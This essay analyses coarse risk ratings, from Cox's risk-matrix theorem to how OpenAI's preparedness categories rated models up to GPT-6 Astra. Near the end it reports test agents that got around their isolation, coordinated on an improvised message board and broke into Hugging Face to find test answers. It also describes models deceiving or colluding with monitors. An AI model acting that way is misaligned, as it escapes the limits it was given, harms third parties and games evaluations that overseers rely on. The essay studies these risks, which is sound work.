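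By this standard, OpenAI's line between low and medium had no value for decisions about release. A critical commentary, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, said the medium thresholds "don't matter at all". That was a slight exaggeration, since OpenAI said in the o1 card that it had strengthened its safeguards, focusing on persuasion and on chemical and biological threats because these risks had recently risen to medium.

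#### Decisions with different break-even points

A dividing line that suits one decision may not suit another. Suppose a government is considering a measure that costs 100 and would prevent the same harm of 1,000. It needs to know whether the probability is above 10%, but the company tells it only that the probability is above 1%. If the probability is 5% in half of those cases and 40% in the other half, the government should act every time, at a cost of 100. If it knew the exact probability, it would act only at 40%, and its average cost, including expected harm, would be 75. Relying on the company's line, which was perfect for the company's own decision, therefore costs the government an average of 25 per case.

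Three lines, at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, would serve people whose options cost 1, 10 and 100 respectively. The best argument for a scale with about four levels is probably that it can suit several kinds of decision at once, if someone has chosen the lines with those decisions in mind.

These comparisons also assume that someone knows the true probability. A company that mistakes a 5% risk for a 0.2% risk would skip the safeguard and lose 50 on average, instead of the 10 it would pay by following the broad label. A precise estimate is better than a coarse rating only if it is accurate enough to put the risk on the correct side of the threshold for using the safeguard.

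### Why no risk matrix can rank every risk correctly

Researchers have studied the mathematics of coarse ratings most closely in risk matrices, which are grids that plot likelihood against severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) set out what these grids can and can't do. He treats risk as expected harm, with probability and severity each measured from 0 to 1.

As Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains, Cox started from three conditions that a sensible matrix should meet:

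- **Weak consistency:** every risk rated high has a greater expected harm than every risk rated low.
- **Betweenness:** when probability and severity rise together, the rating doesn't jump from low to high without passing through a level in between.
- **Consistent colouring:** risks with the same expected harm get the same rating, at least at the top and bottom of the scale. (Matrices usually show their ratings as colours.)

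Cox limited the third condition to the extremes because no grid can meet it everywhere. An expected harm of 0.2 can come from a probability of 1 and a severity of 0.2, from about 0.45 and 0.45, or from 0.2 and 1. On a graph, all the points with that expected harm form a downward-sloping curve. The borders of the cells are vertical or horizontal, so they can't follow the curve, and some cells must contain risks with expected harms both above and below 0.2.

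This also explains why a high cell can't share a side with a low one. If it did, the curve through the middle of the shared side would leave part of the low cell above it and part of the high cell below it. Some risks rated low would then be greater than some rated high, which would violate weak consistency.

For a three-by-three grid with three ratings, only one pattern meets all the conditions. The table compares it with a more familiar pattern.

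| Probability | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Familiar: medium. Cox: low | Familiar: high. Cox: medium | Both: high |
| Medium | Both: low | Both: medium | Familiar: high. Cox: medium |
| Low | Both: low | Both: low | Familiar: medium. Cox: low |

The familiar pattern fails the betweenness condition where the corner of a low cell touches the corner of a high one. If the levels are divided at one third and two thirds, a risk with a probability of 0.33 and a severity of 0.66 is rated low. Raising each by 0.01 changes the rating to high, although the expected harm grows only from 0.22 to 0.23.

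Cox's pattern avoids the jump, but it rates everything in the lowest third of probability as low, whatever the severity. Few people think any particular AI catastrophe has a yearly chance above one third. A matrix with evenly spaced cuts would therefore rate almost all of these catastrophes low, so its ratings would carry almost no information.

#### Ties and reversals

Most pairs of risks are hard to rank from their ratings alone. Cox's pattern has five low cells, three medium and one high. If probability and severity are independent and evenly spread, two randomly chosen risks get the same rating 43% of the time, and the matrix doesn't show which is larger. The higher-rated risk is certain to be larger only if one is rated high and the other low, which happens 12% of the time. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs,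 for example less than 10%.

In the remaining cases, the ratings can put two risks in the wrong order. On the familiar pattern, a risk with probability 0.34 and severity 0.67 is rated high, with an expected harm of 0.23. A risk with probability 0.32 and severity 0.99 is rated only medium, though its expected harm is 0.32. Someone who dealt with the high risk first would be starting with the smaller one. Cox's pattern also puts them in the wrong order, rating the first risk medium and the second low. This can happen because weak consistency guarantees only that every risk rated high is larger than every risk rated low.

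Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example that Cox gave from an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency level, so the size of a single spill decides the rating, and the 10-pound leak is rated high while the one-ounce leak is rated medium. But the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other.

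### Ratings that do worse than chance

Most seriously, Cox showed that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when more severe risks tend to be less likely, because decisions based on it may then be worse than random.

His example uses a two-by-two matrix. A risk is high if probability and severity are both in the upper half, low if both are in the lower half, and medium otherwise. Suppose probability and severity always add up to 0.75.

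| Probability | Severity | Rating | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | Medium | 0.090 |

On this line, every medium risk has a smaller expected harm than every low one. Someone who used the ratings to decide which of two risks was larger would be wrong whenever the ratings differed, while tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time.

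Real risks don't fall on a perfect line as they do in this example, but the general pattern is common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) point out in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* that people work hardest to prevent the hazards with the worst consequences, which makes those hazards rarer.

One study tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that patients could catch from blood transfusions in Canada, using data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81). The study used a matrix with logarithmic scales, on which each level covers values about ten times as large as the level below.

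The matrix did reasonably well with the real infections, since every one it rated medium had a higher calculated risk than every one it rated low. But the low rating covered calculated risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. Vatanpour and her co-authors found a reversal only after they added four invented infections that fitted the general trend. The matrix rated two of these as medium, with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, but rated a real virus with a calculated risk of 3 as low.

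The researchers concluded that the danger is real but was of limited practical importance in their data, and they didn't recommend abandoning matrices. The test was fairly lenient, because the real infections fell into only two of the four ratings. The numbers it compared the matrix with were also rough, because they relied on severity figures the researchers had assigned by judgement rather than on measured harm.

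### Rankings that depend on the numbering

Many organisations give each level a number and multiply the numbers to get a risk score. Krisper objects that the products mean nothing, because the scales are ordinal. Nobody would multiply the words "high" and "moderate", but the same operation looks reasonable once 3 and 2 replace the words.

A paper by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, summarised by the oil-industry magazine JPT in *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, showed how arbitrary the results of a risk matrix can be. They reviewed 30 oil and gas papers that recommended matrices and showed them in use. In 25 of these, a higher number meant a more likely or more serious event, while in the other five it meant a less likely or less serious one. The choice of numbering can change which risk ranks first.

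Suppose two risks are each rated on five-level scales for probability and severity. One is at the lowest level for probability and the highest for severity, as many catastrophes are. The other is at the second-lowest level for probability and the middle level for severity.

| Numbering | First risk | Second risk | Which ranks as worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, highest score is worst | 1 × 5 = 5 | 2 × 3 = 6 | Second |
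| 5 to 1, lowest score is worst | 5 × 1 = 5 | 4 × 3 = 12 | First |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, highest score is worst | 1 × 16 = 16 | 2 × 4 = 8 | First |

Only the numbers assigned to the levels have changed, not the risks. Krisper lists the third numbering as one of several in use.

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also varied the width of the levels. Under some of the scoring systems, a small shift in the boundary between two levels led to a large change in the ranking. There are no established rules for setting these boundaries, and many companies use the ones in their own manuals.

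Cox raises a related problem with uncertain outcomes. If an attack has a 90% chance of killing 100 people and a 10% chance of killing a million, one assessor might rate its severity by the most likely outcome, 100 deaths, and another by the average, about 100,000. Both would be following the instructions on a form that asks only for "severity". Partly for this reason, Cox warns that two users may give opposite ratings to the same risk.

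### Defences and repairs

People who use matrices don't usually defend the mathematics behind them. Julian Talbot, a risk consultant who has replied to Cox, argues that matrices start useful discussions, keep workshops on track and make priorities somewhat more consistent. Talbot (2018) thinks the discussion is sometimes worth more than the rating, and he accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading results. This is a fair defence of holding the workshop, but it gives little reassurance to someone who sees only the rating.

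Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel couldn't find a published study showing that risk matrices improve decisions, and they put the burden of proof on people who recommend using them. Cox also found little rigorous research on the question, so the mathematical results show what can go wrong but not how often.

Logarithmic scales have the clearest mathematical justification of the proposed repairs. Levine, whose 2012 paper Vatanpour and colleagues discuss, recommended them because real probabilities and losses often range over many orders of magnitude. Each level could cover a tenfold range, such as a probability of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, or 100 to 1,000 deaths. Adding the level numbers then makes sense, because adding logarithms multiplies the original quantities.

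Reversals can still happen, but only between scores one step apart, so users can trust larger differences. A cell that covers a tenfold range of probability and a tenfold range of severity covers a hundredfold range of expected harm. A score one step higher covers a range that starts and ends ten times higher, so the two ranges overlap and the scores can put two risks in the wrong order. Scores two steps apart have no overlap, so the higher score always means greater expected harm. Levine still thought that matrices were "often uninformative and occasionally misleading" for negatively correlated risks.

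Drinking-water planners in Alberta used a different fix: they multiplied numerical scores for frequency and consequence, then used the product to place each risk in the matrix. Vatanpour and her co-authors think this probably avoids worse-than-random ratings, as long as the scores are valid. Krisper would go further and replace the matrix with estimated ranges and probability distributions.

In 2013, also in reply to Cox, Ball and Watt objected that how best to spend money on safety depends on much more than likelihood and consequence. Changing the scale doesn't answer this objection. In the earlier example, whether a 5% risk justifies action also depends on whether the safeguard costs 10 or 100, and the matrix doesn't include that cost.

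### What applies to scales of AI capability

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rate abilities and don't multiply a probability level by a severity level, so their scales aren't subject to Cox's rules for colouring a grid or to the finding that rankings depend on how someone numbers the levels. Both would apply if a developer converted its levels into numbers and multiplied them by something else.

With so few levels, two models can get the same rating despite large differences, as o1 and deep research did in biology. Ambiguous inputs are also a problem. Cox's point about spending also applies. If a model is rated High in both biology and cybersecurity, a decision-maker can't tell from the labels where another million dollars of safeguards would prevent more harm.

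#### Two abilities in one scale

A capability scale can also combine more than one dimension, even if it isn't laid out as a matrix. OpenAI's High level in biology is about helping novices make known weapons, while one way to reach Critical is by helping experts make new ones. In principle, a model could help experts a great deal but novices very little, and so reach Critical without having the ability that defines High.

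OpenAI also links the two levels to different kinds of harm, with High tied to more frequent attacks by non-state groups and Critical to new threats that could kill millions. Suppose a High model adds 5 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 2,000 people, and a Critical model adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of one that kills 2 million. The expected harm would be 100 deaths a year from the High model and 20 from the Critical model, so the model with the lower rating would do more expected harm. In practice, a Critical model would probably help novices too, and its expected harm would include both kinds of attack. A higher level therefore usually does mean greater expected harm, but the definitions don't guarantee it.

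#### When readers take capability for risk

Negative correlation is a bigger concern for anyone who treats a capability rating as a measure of risk. The most capable models have the strictest safeguards, largely because their high ratings require them, so capability and exposure are negatively correlated. Cox found that ratings can mislead most in this situation.

In an invented example with two models, an attacker succeeds with either one only if its safeguards fail and its help is good enough.

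| Model | Chance that the attacker succeeds with the model's full help | Chance of getting past the safeguards | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated High | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Rated below High | 0.5% | 20% | 0.1% |

The lower-rated model is five times as dangerous in use. The rating still works as a trigger, since the High label is why the first model has such strong safeguards. But a customer, journalist or official who used the labels to judge which model was more dangerous to the public would choose the wrong one. How often this happens depends on how well the safeguards work. If attackers could easily get around both sets, the more capable model would again be the more dangerous.

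### The open-ended top level

The highest level on a severity scale usually has a lower limit but no upper one. In the oil-industry paper, a typical top level starts at losses of $20 million. The same level would include a loss 2,500 times as large, such as the roughly $50 billion BP lost after the Macondo oil well blew out in 2010.

The range is even wider for AI, because OpenAI's main framework sets no maximum for severe harm. An attack that kills 2,000 people and one that kills 2 million are both "severe".

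That difference can change whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Suppose a safeguard costs as much as a government would normally spend to save 20 lives. If the disaster it prevents would kill 2,000 people, the safeguard is worth having when the probability of the disaster is above 1%. If the disaster would kill 2 million, the threshold is 0.001%. An official who knows only that the harm is severe can't tell which threshold to use.

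A top level with no upper limit is a smaller problem when very large events add little to the total harm, but that may not be true of catastrophes. In an invented example, three kinds of disaster all fall into the top level.

| Deaths | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| 2 million | 1 in 100,000 | 20 |

The rarest disaster accounts for 20 of the 26 expected deaths a year. An analyst who assumed that every disaster in the top level was near that level's lower limit would estimate only about 2.4, less than a tenth of the true figure. The scale divides the harms that contribute little to the total into several levels but groups the disasters that cause nearly all the expected deaths into one.

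A developer could add levels at the top, each ten times as large as the one below. Krisper also mentions that people tend to avoid the most extreme rating on a scale, so they may be willing to use the current top level once there is another above it. The new top level would still have no upper limit, but if it started at a billion deaths, the worst outcome in it would kill at most about eight times as many people as the mildest.

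A capability scale has no natural maximum. A successor to Astra that was ten times as good at breaking into computer systems would get the same Critical rating. If every new flagship model is rated Critical, the rating will carry no more information than a medium rating did for persuasion.

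## How are ratings in separate categories combined into one label?

A developer may rate a model separately for biology, cybersecurity and other dangers, but people often want a single rating for the whole model. The developer can derive this overall label by taking the highest category rating, averaging the ratings, or adding them up with some weighted more than others. It can also publish no overall label.

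### How GPT-4o became "medium"

In the system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI said that a model's overall risk is "determined by the highest risk across all categories". Its Safety Advisory Group had recommended rating GPT-4o, before safeguards, as borderline medium for persuasion and low for everything else, so the company rated the model medium overall.

OpenAI attributed this rule to its 2023 framework. The framework doesn't state the rule in those words, and its sample scorecard has no row for an overall rating. But it does include OpenAI's commitment not to release a model if any category was still above medium after safeguards. A model stays within that limit exactly when its highest rating after safeguards is medium or lower, so the rule follows from the release limit.

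OpenAI also used the highest rating within the persuasion category, where it tested text and voice separately. For text, it measured how much GPT-4o's articles and chatbots shifted people's opinions on political topics, and compared them with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was no more persuasive overall, but it beat the human writing in 3 of 12 cases, just enough to cross the threshold for medium that OpenAI had set in advance. For voice, in a study of more than 3,800 people, the model's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human recordings, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human ones. OpenAI rated text medium and voice low, so it rated persuasion medium, which made GPT-4o's overall rating medium.

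### What the highest rating leaves out

Six months later, OpenAI gave its deep research model the same overall label, although that model was rated medium in all four categories. The two models differed greatly in ability. GPT-4o had failed all 100 trials of tasks related to copying itself and gaining resources, and it had solved only 1% of professional-level hacking challenges. Deep research was good enough at coding to be rated medium for autonomy, and it was the first OpenAI model rated medium for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* also reports a medium overall rating, for a model with three medium ratings and one low.

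Likewise, a model with one high rating and a model with five both get the label "high", though the second gives attackers many more ways to do harm and needs more kinds of safeguards.

Four categories with four levels each can produce 4⁴ = 256 sets of ratings. If the overall label is the highest of the four ratings, one set gives low, 15 give medium, 65 give high and 175 give critical. Readers can therefore infer all four ratings from an overall low, but if the label is critical they can infer only that at least one category is critical.

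The rule gives all eight models that OpenAI rated on the four-level scale the same label, medium, because each was rated medium for persuasion and no higher in any other category. Without persuasion, GPT-4o and Operator would have been low and the other six would still have been medium.

The rule still makes sense for deciding whether to release a model. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is no safer because it is bad at hacking, and one unacceptable danger is reason enough to hold it back. But staff who choose the safeguards need the separate ratings. In 2023, OpenAI said one of its reasons for having categories was that it could fit its safeguards to a particular danger and have less need for broad, disruptive measures.

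### Small risks add up

Taking the highest rating can also understate the total danger. Suppose a model creates five independent risks of disaster, each with a 1% chance of happening in a year. The chance that none happens is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, so the chance of at least one is 4.9%.

Suppose probabilities from 0.1% to 2% are rated medium and those from 2% to 10% are rated high. Each of the five risks is medium, so the highest is too, but the chance of at least one disaster is high.

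The answer changes if the risks share a cause. For example, if the theft of the model's weights would lead to all five disasters, and none could happen without it, the chance of at least one disaster would be just 1%. The table also includes an intermediate case in which a shared cause accounts for about half of each risk.

| How the five risks are related | Chance of at least one disaster | Expected number of disasters per year |
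|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| About half of each risk has a shared cause | 3.0% | 0.05 |
| Fully dependent | 1.0% | 0.05 |

If the harms simply add together, the expected harm in the last column is five times that of a single risk in every row. When the risks are fully dependent, disaster happens less often, but all five disasters happen at once. Dependence therefore greatly affects the chance of any catastrophe without changing the expected harm.

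This also limits how misleading the highest rating can be. Total expected harm is at least the largest single risk, and at most that risk multiplied by the number of categories. If each level covers a tenfold range of expected harm and there are fewer than ten categories, the total can be at most one level above the highest rating, which is a fairly small error by the standards of this field. But this limit applies only to scales that measure expected harm, and developers' capability levels don't.

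A company that limits each risk separately has a related problem, because its total risk is higher than any one limit. If it accepts a 1% yearly chance of disaster in each of five independent categories, it accepts a 4.9% chance overall, and a sixth category would raise that to 5.9%. To keep the total at 1%, it would have to hold each of the five to about 0.2%.

### Why averaging is worse

Averaging ratings means first turning them into numbers. The levels are ordinal, so there is no correct way to do this, and the choice of numbers can change which model looks more dangerous. The table shows four invented models, each rated in five categories. The levels from low to critical count as 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one version and as 1, 2, 4 and 8 in the other.

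| Ratings | Highest rating | Average using 1, 2, 3, 4 | Average using 1, 2, 4, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critical, four low | Critical | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Five medium | Medium | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One high, four low | High | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Five high | High | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The model with a critical rating comes out safer than the one with five medium ratings under the first numbering, but more dangerous under the second. Multiplying the levels of a risk matrix has the same flaw. Taking the highest rating avoids it because the levels only need to be ranked.

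Averaging also lets a safe category offset a dangerous one. Under the first numbering, the model with one critical rating averages 1.6, closest to medium. If OpenAI had applied its 2023 limits to the average, it could have released this model. Under its actual rules, it would have had to stop developing the model until safeguards brought the critical rating down. A developer could also lower the average without making anything safer, by adding a category in which its models are harmless or by splitting a harmless category in two.

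The median, or middle rating, is a valid average for an ordinal scale, but it would be even more misleading here, because the median of one critical rating and four low ones is low.

#### Would weights help?

A developer could give some categories more weight than others. If the critical rating is in cybersecurity and cybersecurity counts three times as much as each other category, the model's average rises from 1.6 to 2.3, which is still closest to medium. Cybersecurity would have to count at least four times as much for the result to reach high, and at least 20 times as much for it to reach critical. The developer would also have to know in advance which category would be the dangerous one, because it can't give every category 20 times the weight of the others.

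Weighted sums work well when the numbers measure harm. If analysts estimate that a model adds 40 expected deaths a year through biology and 5 through cyberattacks, they can add these to get 45. They could also weight deaths and financial losses to put both in one unit. But analysts with such estimates would not need the levels.

#### A well-known set of averaged grades

In the AI Safety Index, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, independent reviewers give each AI company letter grades in several areas, such as governance, information sharing and plans for existential safety. The institute converts the letters into numbers and averages them to get an overall grade, much as American universities calculate a grade-point average. In the July 2025 edition, no company scored above a D for existential safety, but better grades in other areas raised Anthropic's overall grade to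 a C+, the highest of any company.

These grades are for companies' practices, not for the danger of any model. A company with excellent practices could build a more dangerous model than a careless company whose model is too weak to do much harm. Averaging is easier to defend for practices, since a company can partly make up for weak governance by being open with outsiders. But the existential safety grade is more useful to someone who mainly wants to know whether a company is ready for a catastrophe.

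### Doing without an overall label

Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI sets requirements and reports results separately for each category. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. In biology, OpenAI ran four current tests for signs of Critical ability, and Astra fell short of the provisional threshold on all of them. Its best score was 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75, on a test that involved predicting how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals.

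Someone who shortens this to "Astra is a Critical model" unintentionally applies the highest-rating rule and leaves out the result for biology. OpenAI can't stop people from doing this, but readers can at least look up the separate ratings.

Anthropic also moved away from a single label for each model in 2024, and Google DeepMind sets its levels separately for each kind of danger.

A compromise would be to publish the highest rating along with the number of categories that reached it. GPT-4o would have been "medium in one of four categories" and deep research "medium in four of four", which would have shown the difference between them. The count still wouldn't show whether one ability makes another more dangerous.

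### When abilities combine

All the rules so far treat the categories as separate, but two abilities that are each manageable can be much more dangerous together. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that the categories were "likely to interact with each other", and said it had grouped risks partly for operational efficiency.

Suppose that safeguards stop all but 1 in 1,000 attempts to get a model's help with a biological weapon. If the model can also weaken its own safeguards and tends to do so, 1 in 50 attempts might succeed. The danger from biological misuse would then be 20 times as great, but the model's biology rating would stay the same because its biological capabilities have not changed.

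Version 2 deals with some of these combinations through its research categories, which have no levels of their own but can change what a High or Critical rating requires. OpenAI describes two that work in this way:

- **Long-range autonomy** is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to complete something like a cyberattack, without a person directing it. If a model with this ability is High or Critical in any rated category, OpenAI's planned response is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment.
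- **Undermining safeguards** covers deception, collusion with the AI models that monitor it, and sabotage such as hiding flaws in safety code. If a model that does this is High or Critical in any category, the argument that its safeguards are good enough has to hold up despite that behaviour.

A model rated High in biology normally needs strong security and safeguards against misuse. If the model is also highly autonomous, OpenAI would have to show that the model won't cause the harm by itself. Two models with identical ratings in every category could therefore need different protections.

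Cybersecurity is unusual in this scheme because a High rating in it is partly a warning about the other categories. OpenAI says that a highly autonomous model with strong hacking skills might get past the systems that confine and monitor it, which could weaken the company's control over "all other risks".

OpenAI said, for example, that its framework required safeguards for Astra even when only the company's own staff were using the model, because Astra combined hacking skills with the ability to act autonomously. An overall label of Critical would have correctly shown how serious this was, but not that autonomy was part of the reason.

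These rules work only if the company tests for the abilities that trigger them. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on OpenAI's July 2025 release, complained that the company didn't seem to be running tests of autonomy, even though such tests were central to its plans. This is a serious concern because OpenAI lists a lack of autonomous ability as one possible reason to consider a model safe from misalignment.

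Another approach is to combine the categories in a single scale. OpenAI's governance framework does this for loss of control, where each tier describes both how skilled a model is and how well it can deceive people. But these two abilities may not rise together. A model that works as well as a human expert but can't reliably evade detection is too skilled for Tier 1 and not deceptive enough for Tier 2.

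### Which dangers count

An overall label covers only the categories a company chooses to rate. Under the highest-rating rule, leaving out a danger has the same effect as rating it low. OpenAI's sample scorecard from 2023 had a row for "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers nobody had yet thought of, and showed an imaginary model rated low for them. It is hard to see what evidence could support such a rating.

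#### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

OpenAI's most disputed choice was to remove persuasion from its rated categories in April 2025. In 2023, it had written that a model rated high for persuasion "could dramatically affect elections" and that one rated critical would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria for these categories.

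The company didn't say which criteria persuasion failed, but it stressed that the framework covers only severe harm, which it defines by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A manipulated election could do enormous damage without measurably meeting that definition. Persuasion may also have failed the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, since propaganda usually works slowly and other people can answer it.

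OpenAI also gave a more practical reason, which was that many of the problems need "solutions at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for laws and technical standards that help people see where content came from.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had said it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion. One of its three tests measured how convincingly a model could argue in response to a stated opinion. In the other two, the model tried to get GPT-4o to donate money or say a particular word in a simulated game. Real influence campaigns also depend on how people personalise and spread the content, and those that OpenAI had detected often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance. This is a strong criticism of the tests, but it supports replacing them at least as much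 as dropping the category.

#### The reaction

The outside experts quoted in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) disagreed about the decision. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called it a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, objected that it ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through the terms of service. He said the danger is hard to test before release and vaguer than that of a chemical attack or a cyberattack.

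Researchers can test persuasion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (2025)* still treated it as a separate risk area, and reported that a version of GPT-4o succeeded in 43.5% of its persuasion attempts. It also found that some of the most capable models, including Claude and Gemini models, posed an elevated risk of manipulation. But changing someone's opinion in an experiment is very different from changing an election, so these results don't fully answer the unnamed researcher. Persuasion can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

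Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks lower priority just as AI systems seemed to be approaching them. The published ratings aren't enough to tell whether this happened with persuasion. OpenAI rated its models medium from August 2024 to February 2025, one level below the rating that would have blocked a release under the old rules. The label would have been the same whether the models were getting closer to high or staying where they were.

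The framework omits much more than persuasion. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* compared version 2 with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk compiled at MIT, and found that OpenAI gave low priority to testing for 21 of them. That figure overstates the problem, because the MIT list covers AI harms in general and OpenAI's framework is only for the most severe. Still, it shows that a rating of "below High" in every category is little evidence that a model is safe in other ways.

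#### Back on the list, but without levels

OpenAI brought back harmful manipulation in its May 2026 governance framework as one of four categories of systemic risk. For each of the other three, OpenAI sets out three tiers and says it estimates both the probability and the severity of harm. For manipulation, it says it is at an early stage of developing an approach. The section on manipulation includes the sentence "This risk tier is subject to further research" but describes no tier.

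OpenAI prefers to monitor for manipulation after release, which might well catch an influence campaign that no laboratory test would predict. But without a tier for manipulation, OpenAI has no rating to combine with the others, so a model that became much more manipulative would keep the same ratings. Google does have a Critical level for harmful manipulation, so a model could reach the top of Google's scale because of an ability that OpenAI does not rate.

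## Have the ratings changed what AI developers do?

OpenAI's early ratings gave it little reason to change its plans, because it could release any model rated Medium. In April 2025 it wrote that "our models' own limitations" had so far given it confidence that its models were safe to deploy. The ratings began to burden the company when models reached High. In 2025 OpenAI added safeguards for biology as a precaution, and in February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity.

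AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* traces the new cyber safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and says OpenAI extended them in March to GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model. OpenAI also began a trial of vetted access for security work and offered $10 million in credits to support cyber defence. The high cybersecurity rating meant that one of OpenAI's models had become more useful to attackers, but some coverage treated it as an achievement. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* called it a "significant stride". Someone who read only that headline might think OpenAI's products had become more secure.

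High ratings soon became routine, and a High rating seems to change a company's behaviour most the first time, before the safeguards exist. OpenAI says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after February. But on September 22 it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models rated High in both biology and cybersecurity, with the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. OpenAI had written in 2025 that most releases would probably need few new safeguards.

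A Critical rating should be much more disruptive, because OpenAI's rules for that level apply during a model's development. GPT-6 Astra was the first model rated Critical.

### From the Hugging Face incident to Astra's release

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 11 to 13 | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test |
| July 21 | OpenAI makes its role public |
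| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it will revise its framework |
| September 1 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra |

The incident began as a routine test of how well several models could hack. OpenAI ran the models as agents, copies that carry out tasks by themselves, and intended to isolate them from the internet and from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions, shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. An investigation by METR found that about 700 agents attacked the company over six days and about 1,200 exchanged messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents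 attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Astra was not involved in this. OpenAI's concern about Astra came from separate tests in early August. OpenAI said that those results, together with expert assessments, led it to conclude on the evening of August 6 that it could not rule out the Critical level.

### The evidence for a Critical rating

ExploitBench tests whether a model can write working attacks for 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI warned that the score might be too high, because Astra could have learned about these flaws in training. It therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

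OpenAI's own experts then set Astra to work on a widely used browser and on the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts later found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. It succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours.

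Irregular, an outside security company, found more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra failed all seven of the hardest challenges.

A model can meet the Critical definition by building exploits for "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's experts had tested only two. The company could have used Irregular's findings to argue that Astra was still High. It chose Critical, which is some evidence that it didn't simply read the results in its own favour.

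### What OpenAI paused, and why

| What OpenAI paused | Main reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The incident | OpenAI soon restored a limited form and reviewed the rest one by one |
| Trial-and-error training of its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra | The incident | Two weeks |
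| All training and use of the research model behind most of the attack | The incident | Stopped on July 25 |
| Work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements | Astra's possible Critical rating | From August 7, with much of it still on hold on August 18 |
| Its largest planned training run | Both | Restarted on August 28 |

On August 18, OpenAI gave the incident and Astra's possible rating together as its reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later, it linked the two-week pause to the incident alone.

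The order of events supports the second account. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates OpenAI's presentation there to August 5, the day before staff reached their conclusion about Astra. The slowdown had therefore begun before the rating.

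The possible Critical rating did add its own requirements. From August 7, OpenAI extended its new monitoring, which had covered training and tests, to every use of Astra with tools, including ordinary staff work. It also encrypted saved copies of the model and required Astra-based models to pass alignment tests before most employees could use them for programming. The monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

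These changes are expensive, and OpenAI began them before anyone outside the company could use Astra. But OpenAI's controls had just failed against a different model, so nobody can tell how much the company would have done because of the rating alone.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

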